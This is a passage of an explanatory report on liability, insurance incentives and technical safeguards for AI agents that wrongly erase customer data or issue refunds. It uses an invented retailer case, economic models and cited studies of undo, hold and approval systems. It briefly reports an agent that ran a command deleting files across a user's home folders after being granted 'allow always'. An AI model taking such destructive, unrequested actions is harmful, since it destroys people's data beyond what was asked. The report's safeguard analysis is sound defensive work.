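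Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI mistakes. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well the tool performs, and the policy covers only a decline from that level. If an agent got 1% of requests wrong when the insurer tested it and still gets 1% wrong a year later, such a policy might pay nothing, even if the retailer has compensated hundreds of people. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links its insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard.

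The retailer also has to describe its use of AI agents fairly when it applies for insurance. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can cancel the policy and refuse all claims if a business deliberately or recklessly withheld important information. The retailer could lose its cover if it says that employees review every erasure when they actually approve hundreds an hour without opening the records.

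Vendors need insurance too, because a customer's claim against a bankrupt vendor is worth little. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the risks the new directive adds, including lost data. EU legislators were evidently unsure whether such insurance would be available, since they require the Commission to report on its availability when evaluating the directive.

### Splitting the loss between the parties

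The final split for the retailer in England depends on the contract, the policy and how often the agent made the mistake. All the figures here are invented:

- The Bristol customer recovers £1,750 from the retailer: £1,200 in lost profits, £300 for distress and £250 for a repair that a manufacturer refused to cover without a receipt.
- She keeps the £80 refund.
- The retailer spends £2,000 on investigating and correcting one mistake, or £20,000 on 300 of them.
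- A court finds the vendor 40% responsible for the compensation because of its search function and approval screen.
- The contract caps the vendor's liability at £60,000 a year. It lets the retailer recover a share of the compensation but none of its own costs.
- The retailer has a policy for AI agent errors that covers customers' claims up to £1 million, after an excess of £10,000 that the retailer pays itself.
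- The ICO imposes no fine.

The retailer owed the Leeds customer the refund anyway, so it isn't a loss from the mistake. The last two columns assume that the agent made the same error with 300 customers in a year and each lost as much as the Bristol customer. The two columns differ only in how the policy counts claims.

| | One mistake | 300 mistakes, one insured event | 300 mistakes, 300 separate claims |
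|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | £3,830 | £569,000 | £569,000 |
| Vendor pays | £700 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Insurer pays | £0 | £455,000 | £0 |
| Retailer bears | £3,130 | £54,000 | £509,000 |

For one mistake, the vendor pays 40% of £1,750, or £700. The rest of the compensation is far below the excess, so the insurer pays nothing and the retailer bears about 82% of the loss. If the contract had excluded recourse altogether, the retailer would bear all of it.

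With 300 mistakes, the vendor's 40% share would be £210,000, but the cap reduces it to £60,000. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the retailer's rights against the vendor, but here the retailer has already used up the cap.

The model developer pays nothing in any of these cases. To recover its loss from the developer, the vendor would have to show that the model was at fault. The developer could answer that the vendor's search gave the model two customers and no instruction to ask which one had written.

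The payout depends most on how many insured events the policy counts. If the policy combines all losses from the same cause, the retailer pays one excess and the insurer covers most of the compensation. If it treats each customer as a separate claim, every claim falls below the £10,000 excess and the insurer pays nothing. Without clear wording, the retailer could point to the faulty search as a single cause, and the insurer could point to the agent's 300 separate decisions on different days.

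## Whether liability makes anyone build safer agents

In the last example, the wording of an insurance policy determined whether 300 wrong erasures cost the retailer £54,000 or £509,000. A retailer that expects the larger bill has a reason to prevent the mistakes. Its strength depends mainly on how many of the people harmed will claim and whether the company that could prevent the mistakes is the one that pays.

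### The Hand rule

The usual test of whether a precaution is worth taking comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner is careless if they omit adequate precautions whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner of the barge in that case should have had someone aboard during working hours, and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

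Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so their cost should be compared with the expected loss they prevent. In an invented example, an EU retailer's AI agent handles 100,000 requests a year and wrongly executes 0.1% of them, at a loss of €3,000 each. The 100 mistakes cost €300,000. A hold period, during which someone can still cancel the action, costs €1 a request and catches 80% of the mistakes. It prevents €240,000 in losses for €100,000, so a retailer that omits it is careless under the Hand rule.

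Judges seldom have such exact numbers. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply them, because a claimant could obtain those assessments in a lawsuit. But a company that knows this may prefer not to produce any. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that fear of liability leads companies to hide the findings of their investigations, citing evidence from cyber insurance. A negligence rule can therefore discourage a retailer from measuring its agent's error rate, which the retailer needs to know to choose sensible precautions.

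### Negligence and strict liability

Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care, *x*\*, minimises the total *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains why both of the main liability rules lead a company to choose *x*\*. Under strict liability the company pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimises this total. Under negligence it pays for the harm only if it spent less than *x*\*. It therefore gains nothing by spending more than *x*\*, and spending less would increase its expected total bill.

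A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while one applying negligence must also work out *x*\* and find out what the company did. If a court can't observe some kind of care, it can't include that care in the negligence standard, and companies will neglect it. This favours strict liability for AI agents, because a court can easily see whether a retailer had a hold period but not whether its engineers chose good test cases.

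Both results assume that everyone who suffers a loss claims for it. Suppose claims cover only 20% of the losses, because many people never notice the mistake or don't think it worth pursuing. Under strict liability the hold period then saves the retailer €48,000 and costs it €100,000, so the retailer doesn't buy it. If *s* is the share of losses that people claim, the hold period pays for itself only when

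€240,000 × *s* > €100,000

which means that *s* must exceed about 42%.

Under negligence the break-even share is lower. If courts accept the hold period as reasonable care, a retailer that has one owes nothing for the 20 mistakes that still get through. Buying the hold period then removes the whole expected bill of €300,000 × *s*, so it pays for itself once *s* exceeds one third. At 20% the retailer still wouldn't buy it. In a country where the retailer did, customers would bear the €60,000 in losses from those 20 mistakes.

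Shavell gives an extreme example of harm that nobody sues over. A company will cause a loss of 100 unless it spends 1 on a precaution, which would reduce the probability of the loss to 1%. Suing would cost the victim 200, so the company expects no lawsuit and doesn't take the precaution. If it had expected one, it would have taken the precaution, and the total expected cost, including the lawsuit, would have been 4 instead of 100. A customer who has lost one proof of purchase is in much the same position as that victim.

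If people claim for only 20% of losses, multiplying each award by five would restore the full incentive, but the GDPR does not allow punitive compensation. Fines could also restore the incentive, but the retailer would need to expect another €52,000 a year in penalties for lacking a hold period. If the regulator caught the retailer one year in twenty, the fine would have to be at least €1.04 million, compared with the £18,000 that Birthlink paid.

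Weak liability may still be enough to make a retailer buy a cheaper precaution. Suppose 60% of the mistakes occur in the 10% of requests where the agent's search returned more than one customer. Holding only those requests would cost €10,000 and prevent €144,000 in losses. Even if claims covered only 20% of losses, the retailer would avoid €28,800 in claims, more than the €10,000 cost.

### Choosing between an agent and staff

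People can reduce accidents by spending on care or by doing less of the activity that causes them. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of driving. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care pays for no accidents, so she may go out on a whim even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, she has to count that risk, so she drives less. Taxi companies would raise their fares to cover the accidents, and people would take fewer taxis.

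A retailer can't respond this way to erasure requests, because it must carry out every valid one. It could get slightly fewer requests by collecting less data, which would be welcome, or by making the request form hard to find, which would be illegal. Its main choice is how to process them. Suppose the agent costs €0.60 a request, and staff cost €3.00 but make a tenth as many wrongful erasures.

| Per request | Running cost | Expected loss | Total cost | Retailer's cost if it pays for 20% of losses |
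|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent alone | €0.60 | €3.00 | €3.60 | €1.20 |
| AI agent with hold period | €1.60 | €0.60 | €2.20 | €1.72 |
| Staff | €3.00 | €0.30 | €3.30 | €3.06 |

The agent with a hold period is the best option overall, and strict liability would lead the retailer to choose it if everyone claimed for their losses. If people claim for only 20% of losses, the retailer chooses the agent alone, which is the worst of the three options.

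A negligence rule distorts this choice even if every harmed customer claims, because vicarious liability covers clerks but not AI agents. If staff cost only €1.80 a request, they would be the best option, with a total cost of €2.10. But a retailer that had taken reasonable care would still prefer the agent with a hold period, because it would pay only €1.60 and its customers would bear the remaining losses. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, argue that holding employers equally responsible for clerks and AI agents could discourage AI-driven layoffs.

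### Penalties for acting late

A hold period may also delay people who are entitled to prompt action. Suppose it makes 1,000 of the 100,000 requests late, and each late request costs the retailer €60 in penalties and complaints. The hold period then costs the retailer €160,000 a year, and the break-even share of claims rises from 42% to 67%. If each delay harms the customer by only €10, the hold period is still well worth having, because it prevents €240,000 in losses at a total cost of €110,000. But the retailer's decision depends on what it pays for late requests rather than on the harm to customers. If it paid more than €140 for each one, it would reject the hold period even if it had to pay for every wrongful execution.

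Penalties also affect how sure the agent must be before it acts. If the loss from a wrong erasure (*E*) is nine times the loss from a missed one (*O*), the threshold *E*/(*E* + *O*) is 90%. A retailer that wants to minimise its own costs will instead calculate the threshold from the share of each loss that it expects to pay.

| Share of wrongful-erasure losses the retailer pays | Share of missed-erasure losses it pays | Its threshold for erasing | Result |
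|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | Right balance |
| 20% | 20% | 90% | Right balance, but too little spent on accuracy |
| 20% | 100% | 64% | Too much erasure |
| 50% | 10% | 98% | Too little erasure |

The agent will erase too much where people who request erasure know the deadline and complain, while people whose data it wrongly erases seldom notice. The fines in the EDPB's study also push companies towards erasing too much, because they were for failures to act. The agent will erase too little where customers believe a false confirmation that their data are gone.

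Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom tested a similar imbalance in 2004. Internet providers risked liability if they ignored a valid copyright complaint, but risked almost nothing if they removed a lawful page. Nas posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten providers and then complained in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven providers removed the text. The sample was very small, but the result is what one would expect from the unequal penalties.

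### Splitting control between deployer and developer

The discussion so far has assumed that only the retailer can prevent mistakes, but its vendor and the model developer can prevent some too. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply.

For confusion over names, that party is probably the vendor. Suppose it serves 200 retailers like this one. For €500,000 a year, it could make its agent ask for an order number whenever a search returns two people. This would halve each retailer's losses, preventing €30 million in total. Each retailer's share of the cost would be €2,500, compared with €100,000 for a hold period.

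The retailer is better placed to prevent other mistakes, such as applying last year's returns policy. Shavell notes that the idea of a single least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. If both must take care to prevent it, each needs an incentive to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that any party that faces no liability will invest too little in safety, and that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

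*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of one developer and several competing companies that use its AI. The developer isn't liable for accidents, but it can charge more for safer AI. It may still invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the benefit. Moving some of the companies' existing liability to the developer changes only the price, since the developer raises its fees to cover what it now has to pay. Adding new liability can increase or decrease investment in safety, because it makes each prevented accident more valuable but also reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for.

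That result depends on companies being able to tell which models are safer when they buy one. Shavell describes restaurant customers who know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A careful restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one, so without liability it has no reason to be careful. Retailers that buy AI agents are in a similar position, because the usual test scores don't distinguish wrong refunds from missing ones. The less a retailer can judge an agent before buying it, the stronger the case for making the vendor directly liable.

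A weak safety standard that applies only to deployers can make an AI product less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general system and a deployer that adapts it. In a simple case, the two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion, and without regulation each would add one unit of safety, for a total of two. If a regulator then requires the deployer to bring the product's total safety to 1.6, the developer can add nothing, because it knows the deployer must make up the difference. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Standards for both companies can prevent this.

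Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to how the earlier model represents costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model uses data from real companies, so the models can show what might happen but not how likely it is.

### Caps, insolvency and insurance

Suppose courts hold the vendor responsible for 40% of the compensation, and people claim for 20% of losses. The vendor then expects to pay €24,000 for each retailer, or €12,000 if it adds the question about order numbers. Adding the question costs €500,000 and would save €2.4 million across 200 retailers, so the vendor makes the change. Even a small liability for each retailer is enough to justify it, because the same change reduces losses for all of them.

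Suppose everyone claims, but the vendor's contracts cap its liability at €60,000 per retailer. The vendor's 40% share would be €120,000 without the change and €60,000 with it, but under the cap it pays €60,000 either way, so the change saves it nothing. A cap weakens the vendor's incentive most when mistakes are frequent and people claim for them.

Insolvency has the same effect as a liability cap equal to the company's assets. A vendor with €1 million in assets loses no more from €10 million in claims than from €1 million. Joint liability protects the customer and gives the retailer a reason to choose a vendor that can pay, but it gives the insolvent vendor no extra reason to improve its product.

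Insurance doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to take care. Shavell explains that an insurer that can observe precautions will charge less to companies that take them. If it can't, it will usually leave the company to bear part of each loss. The retailer would have no reason to pay for a hold period if its insurer charged the same premium with or without one, but a discount of more than €100,000 would make the hold period worthwhile.

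*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other things insurers can do, such as monitoring customers, refusing to cover unsafe ones and paying for safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance, and favours requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks. But even Trout expects insurers to improve safety much less for small losses and product accidents, where market pressure already improves it somewhat. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect that insurance would prevent many wrong refunds.

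### What studies have found

No one seems to have published a measurement of whether liability changes how companies build or supervise AI agents. In the nearest experiment, which was about blame, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted business data. Of these participants, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI itself in at least one case.

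The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user rather than to the company that supplied the system. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the supplier's from 40% to 30%. Real jurors who did the same would reduce the victim's compensation and the supplier's reason to prevent the next accident. The experiment didn't measure precautions, and in England and the EU a judge rather than a jury would normally decide such a case.

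*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, but its comparison is qualitative. Economists have measured the effects of liability in several other fields.

The best evidence comes from medicine. American service members can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study and estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability had led doctors to provide extra treatment that had no visible benefit. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) compared five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found that patient safety in hospitals generally got worse after the caps.

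Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001. Caps on damages for pain and suffering increased complications of labour, but limiting joint liability reduced them. A plausible explanation is that doctors took more care when they could no longer rely on a hospital to pay their share. If so, joint liability between a retailer and its vendor may protect customers financially but reduce safety somewhat.

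Studies disagree on whether reducing drivers' liability leads to more traffic deaths. Some American states replaced many lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), using data from every state for 1970 to 1998, estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Unlike a retailer erasing somebody else's data, drivers also have their own safety to think about.

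Pollution is a closer comparison because polluters also harm strangers who may never sue. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in reducing pollution. This is direct evidence that companies take fewer precautions when they face less liability.

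Disclosure may matter as well as liability. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated that American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%. Telling people that an agent has erased their data would increase the share who can claim, and the retailer's decision depends heavily on that share.

These studies measure different things, so nobody can combine them into a forecast for AI agents. They suggest that liability changes behaviour, usually modestly. If a government wants most retailers to add a hold period, lawsuits alone probably won't be enough.

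### Proposals and objections

**Strict liability for deployers** would compensate people harmed by a careful company's agent and remove the liability advantage of replacing a clerk with software. American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the second condition, which would exclude AI agents once most companies used them. But handling refunds is hardly dangerous in the usual sense, so a legislature would probably have to impose strict liability. Strict liability also wouldn't help when victims never bring claims. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

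**Developer liability** falls on the companies that can fix a fault for everyone at once. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cautions that American product liability is strict in name but has moved towards a negligence standard for faulty designs and warnings. Under a truly strict rule for AI, claimants would not have to show that a safer design was possible.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a second route, in which courts would make developers give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. This could help where each victim's loss is too small to sue over. If a court treated the €100,000 saved by omitting a hold period as such a profit, omitting it would no longer save money, however few customers claimed. It is uncertain whether a court would treat that saving as a profit made at the customers' expense.

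**Certification** would reward companies for precautions before anything goes wrong. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose it for AI agents that operate a user's account on a platform. Certified agents would have a protected right of access, while platforms could still block uncertified ones. They argue that agent providers otherwise invest too little in safety, because platforms and third parties bear some of the harm.

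Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would give certifiers something definite to check. It would require an agent to verify the limits on its task, be open about what it doesn't know, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log. The main danger of certification is making the certificate a complete defence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* opposes blanket immunity for certified companies, calling it a crude substitute for insurance. A company with immunity would gain nothing from any precaution beyond the standard, even a very cheap one.

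Bonds address insolvency by making a company set aside money, or pay someone else to guarantee it, before it starts work. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required this of oil and gas producers. Among small producers, environmental results improved substantially and output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. A similar rule for AI agents would protect customers from vendors that can't pay for the harm they cause, but it would probably also drive some small vendors out of the market.

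**Companies run by AI** are the most radical proposal. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose legal entities that humans own and AI systems manage. Each could hold property and be sued. They argue that holding humans liable won't be enough once AI agents act for long periods without supervision. They also argue that an AI that needs money for its goals would avoid acts that cost it money. An owner could defeat the purpose by leaving very little money in the company. The proposal would add little for a retailer's customer-service agent, because the retailer can already be sued and has assets.

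**Regulation before harm** does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake or suing. A rule requiring the hold period would produce the full net benefit of €140,000 a year even if no customer claimed. But a regulator knows less than a retailer does about the retailer's operations. If another shop's mistakes cost only €500 each, the same rule would make it spend €100,000 to prevent €40,000 in losses.

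A regulator could avoid much of that waste by requiring a hold only for erasures and for closing accounts through which people earn money, where the losses are largest and hardest to repair. It would also have to keep the hold shorter than the time allowed for the operation.

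## Safeguards that fit inside the legal deadlines

A hold period protects people only if it ends before the company has to act. A retailer has a month to answer an erasure request and usually 14 days to pay a refund, so it can spread the work over days or weeks. A bank that must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day has time for little more than an automatic check.

### A staged erasure

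The retailer can divide an erasure into steps and schedule the irreversible one late. No law sets the days in this schedule, but 28 days fit into any calendar month.

| Day | Step | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Record | Logs the request and tells the customer when to expect an answer |
| 0–2 | Verify identity | Compares the sender's address with the account, and asks for an order number if several customers match |
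| 2–4 | Check exceptions and holds | Marks tax records, evidence and unpaid refunds to keep |
| 4 | Restrict | Takes the other data out of everyday use and sends a notice to the contact details in the record |
| 4–11 | Wait | Lets the person who receives the notice object |
| 11 | Erase | Deletes the data from its live systems |
| 11–18 | Propagate | Tells recipients to delete their copies and collects their confirmations |
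| 18–21 | Prove and reply | Searches again, records the result and informs the customer |
| 21–28 | Spare week | Deals with anything that went wrong |

The notice on day 4 is probably the cheapest protection against erasing the wrong person's data. It has to go to the contact details in the record the retailer is about to erase. The Bristol customer would have received it and objected, because she had made no request. If the agent had instead replied to the original message, the Leeds customer would have confirmed that she wanted her data erased, and the retailer would have erased the Bristol customer's data.

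The notice can also list what the customer will lose. The EDPB found that some controllers warn people about the consequences of permanent deletion or let them see their data first. With such a warning, someone who only wanted to leave a mailing list would realize that the retailer was about to delete her proofs of purchase.

If nobody objects, the retailer has to go ahead, because a customer who is entitled to erasure doesn't have to ask twice. An identity check can move the deadline, though, because under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 the one-month period starts only when the retailer has the identity information it asked for. The retailer may ask only if it has reasonable doubts about who the customer is, so it can't delay every request this way.

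### How long the data can wait

The GDPR's one-month limit applies to the reply to an erasure request. The erasure itself must happen "without undue delay", so a simple erasure may be late well before the month ends. "Undue" implies that some delays are acceptable, but the GDPR doesn't list them.

One controller in the EDPB's study used a tool that collected a person's data from all the controller's systems when the retention period ended. The tool moved the data to a separate system that employees could not access, and permanently erased it a month later. The EDPB called this an "interesting solution" and listed a similar one among its best practices, but did not rule on whether the delay was lawful.

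That controller was erasing data at the end of a retention period, so it could start a month early and still finish on time. A controller responding to an erasure request can't start before the request arrives. If it takes four days to check the request and then waits a month, it erases the data around day 34, after the deadline. Wanting a longer hold is not a ground for extending that deadline.

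A week's wait is easier to defend, because the GDPR also requires companies to protect data against accidental destruction, and a short wait gives people time to report mistakes. The retailer could support this argument with a count of the wrong erasures that the notices had stopped. But storing data still counts as processing, and some customers have urgent reasons to end it. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may want her address deleted immediately.

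A fixed one-week wait for every request is therefore hard to justify. The retailer could wait one day if the customer made the request while logged in to her account, and a week if it arrived by email. One national authority in the study examined controllers that deleted data in increments over long periods, and found it difficult to conclude that they had acted without undue delay.

The EDPB describes the separate system as anonymised. If nobody could link its data to a person, the data would no longer be personal, but the company also couldn't use them to restore a record it had erased by mistake. A quarantine from which the retailer can restore a customer's record still holds personal data, so the GDPR still applies to it.

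### Recipients and backups

The retailer should contact recipients only after the wait, because it may need their copies to rebuild a record. Navaie's opinion article *From Rights to Runtime* lists other places an erasure has to reach, including conversation summaries, temporary copies, partners' tools and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, since a company may need it intact after a security incident. It expects the company to keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores from a backup. The list can identify customers by number instead of name.

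A backup may also let the retailer recover data it wrongly erased, but restoring the whole database would cause new errors. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested recovery on files and small databases and found that restoring a saved state could erase other people's later work. The retailer should restore only the Bristol customer's record, so that it keeps newer orders and doesn't bring back data it properly erased for other customers.

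### Keeping the irreversible call away from the model

The AEPD recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, letting higher permissions expire, and checking the inputs to its tools against rigid formats. For erasure, the agent could search for the customer and propose a deletion, but have no credential that can delete anything. An ordinary program would then check that the waiting period has ended and that no litigation hold applies before carrying out the deletion.

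The program can catch a wrong customer number only if it has information that did not come from the agent. If the agent fills in both the customer number and the order number from the Bristol record, the two will match even if that record is the wrong one. The program should therefore take the sender's address or the order number directly from the customer's message.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into the software that runs an agent's tools. The software makes reversible changes immediately and undoes them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, until the task is ready to finish, and meanwhile reports the call to the agent as queued. In one test it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This works only if someone has correctly classified each tool as reversible or not.

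*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also delays external actions and checks the task as a whole before releasing them. In one case, the system stopped a cleanup command inside a permitted folder because it would have deleted more files than a set limit. Such a limit would help against an agent that starts erasing thousands of customers' records, but not against a single wrong erasure.

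### Undoing what the agent did

A compensating transaction is a second act that offsets the first, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and, if the task fails and retrying doesn't help, runs the matching compensations in reverse order. If the system finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. That assumption is dangerous for permanent erasure, which has no compensation because nobody can undo it.

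| Study | Tasks | Result with the safeguard | Result without it | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 30 τ-bench shop tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call | 57% completed cleanly | 0% to 7% with six alternatives, 53% with a seventh that replays from a saved point | Microseconds per call |
| Chen and colleagues | 45 workflows with a risky step | Stopped all 45 in time | Stopped none, or 14 with existing defences | 23% more time if reviewers approve everything |
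| Perera and colleagues | τ²-bench shop tasks | 100% success | 90% success | 35% more text processed, but 21% less time |

In the last row, success includes handing the task to a person without leaving anything half done. Most of these tests concern technical faults or unsafe actions, and a valid call that names the wrong customer is neither, so the results are weak evidence of how often such systems would have protected the Bristol customer.

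Checking in advance that an action can be undone also helps. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a server-repair agent that first tests in an isolated copy whether it could reverse a change. It reversed 90% of the repairs that went wrong, compared with 55% for an agent without this check.

A stricter approach is to block any agent action that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in three kinds of customer service. Average scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service, and the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A retailer that blocks a refund it owes also commits a wrongful omission.

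Recovery looks much less reliable in public reports than in these tests. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people using recovery features in real work with AI agents. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Of 15 reports of rolling back changes, 1 described full success. None of the 38 agent products and frameworks studied could compensate for effects on outside systems. Most of the evidence came from bug reports, which people seldom write when things go well, so these figures are not failure rates.

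### Refunds

A daily limit on total refunds is more useful than a limit on each refund, because it caps the loss when an agent repeats an error. A limit on each refund would not have stopped an £80 mistake.

The retailer should match each refund to a returned item and its original order before paying it. That check would have caught this error, because the Bristol customer had returned nothing. The name check used by British and EU banks would not have caught it, because it compares the name on a transfer with the name on the receiving account, and both customers are called Anna Clarke.

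The retailer also needs its own refund queue, because Stripe allows only a very short time to cancel a refund. Consumer law requires payment without undue delay and within 14 days, so the queue should hold each refund for a day or two rather than two weeks. That is enough time to compare the day's refunds with the warehouse's record of returns.

Duplicate refunds need a different safeguard. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where a payment or other change goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The agents completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was missing, they succeeded in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle, and simply retrying caused a duplicate in 53% of trials.

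An idempotency key, a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, prevents this. With these keys, success rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a bank transfer. But only three of the twelve services in the test supported them, so the retailer should check that its payment service does. The main tests used small, older models, though newer commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery.

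### Account closures

The equivalent sequence for an account is to suspend it, let the owner download her data and appeal, and only then delete it. Suspension already harms someone who earns money through the account. If a customer asked for the closure, there is usually no urgency, so the retailer can send the notice and leave the shop open during the wait.

A downloadable file of receipts and sales records would have preserved the Bristol customer's proofs of purchase. The retailer should offer it only inside the account, because emailing it to the requester would have sent her data to the Leeds customer.

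The appeal period determines how long the company needs the evidence. A platform covered by the DSA must accept complaints for at least six months, and it can hardly reconsider a closure after deleting the posts that led to it. It can keep that evidence, restrict its use, and erase the rest of the account earlier.

### Whether human approval works

AEPD attaches conditions to its advice to require human approval before permanent deletion or payment. The reviewer needs the authority to change the result, suitable training, freedom from pressure, enough time for each decision and the relevant information, which the retailer's employee lacked. AEPD suggests a second reviewer for decisions with a large impact on people.

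Giving reviewers enough time is the most expensive condition to meet. Waghmare and Sufi tested a policy that required approval for any action that wasn't fully reversible. Across 1,209 recorded tasks in which nobody was attacking the agent, the policy would have required about 1.6 approvals per task. At that rate, a retailer with 100,000 requests a year would need about 157,000 approvals. Spending three minutes on each would take five full-time employees, while spending 30 seconds would take less than one. If the agent makes 300 wrongful executions a year, a reviewer would see one in roughly 520 approvals.

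People are poor at finding such rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched images for a tool, the way airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Automation bias makes human review less reliable. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people in a simulated flight task followed a computer's wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it. In a later study by the same group, two-person crews did no better than individuals, which casts doubt on whether adding a second reviewer helps. Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment also went out despite three approvals.

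Frequent warnings also lose their effect. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, though some of those alerts were irrelevant. None of these studies involved AI agents, so we can't use them to predict how many mistakes the retailer's staff would miss. But Hapuarachchi describes a case in which a user chose "allow always" for a stalled software installation and the agent then ran a command that deletes files across the user's home folders.

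The retailer would probably do better to review fewer requests more carefully. If 10% of searches return more than one customer, spending three minutes on each of those requests takes 500 hours a year. The screen should show all the matching customers next to the sender's address. The retailer can measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by mixing in fake requests that change nothing when approved. Some controllers in the EDPB's study already use fake requests to train staff. Reviewing only doubtful cases departs from a literal reading of AEPD's advice, but AEPD presents deletion and payment as examples of what a company may include.

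Approval can also make the reviewer easy to blame for a system failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the supervisor as a threat, and says that supervision cannot replace the controller's care in designing the process and choosing the agent.

The law is mostly consistent with this, since the Bristol customer can claim against the retailer, and *juris* prevents the retailer from escaping liability just by blaming an employee. But the retailer could still discipline her. To judge her fairly, it needs a record of what the screen displayed and how many other approvals she had to handle that hour.

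### Proving that the data are gone

A company has to show what it erased without keeping the erased data. The EDPB recommends verifying each erasure and being able to demonstrate it, and describes software that records deletions automatically. For the Bristol customer, the record might contain the request number, her customer number, the time, the approving employee, and a count of what the program deleted (37 orders, 112 messages and two warranty documents). The retailer could then identify whom it had harmed and roughly what she had lost, which Birthlink could not do.

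Such a record can still be personal data, even if it replaces each email address with a hash (a code calculated from the address), because anyone with a list of addresses can calculate their codes and compare. Including a secret key in the calculation makes this much harder. The retailer should still restrict access to the record and delete it once it is no longer needed for legal claims, which English customers can generally bring for up to six years.

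An undo log, by contrast, contains the erased data, so it has to expire when the hold ends. Otherwise the retailer will have a second database of the customer data it erased.

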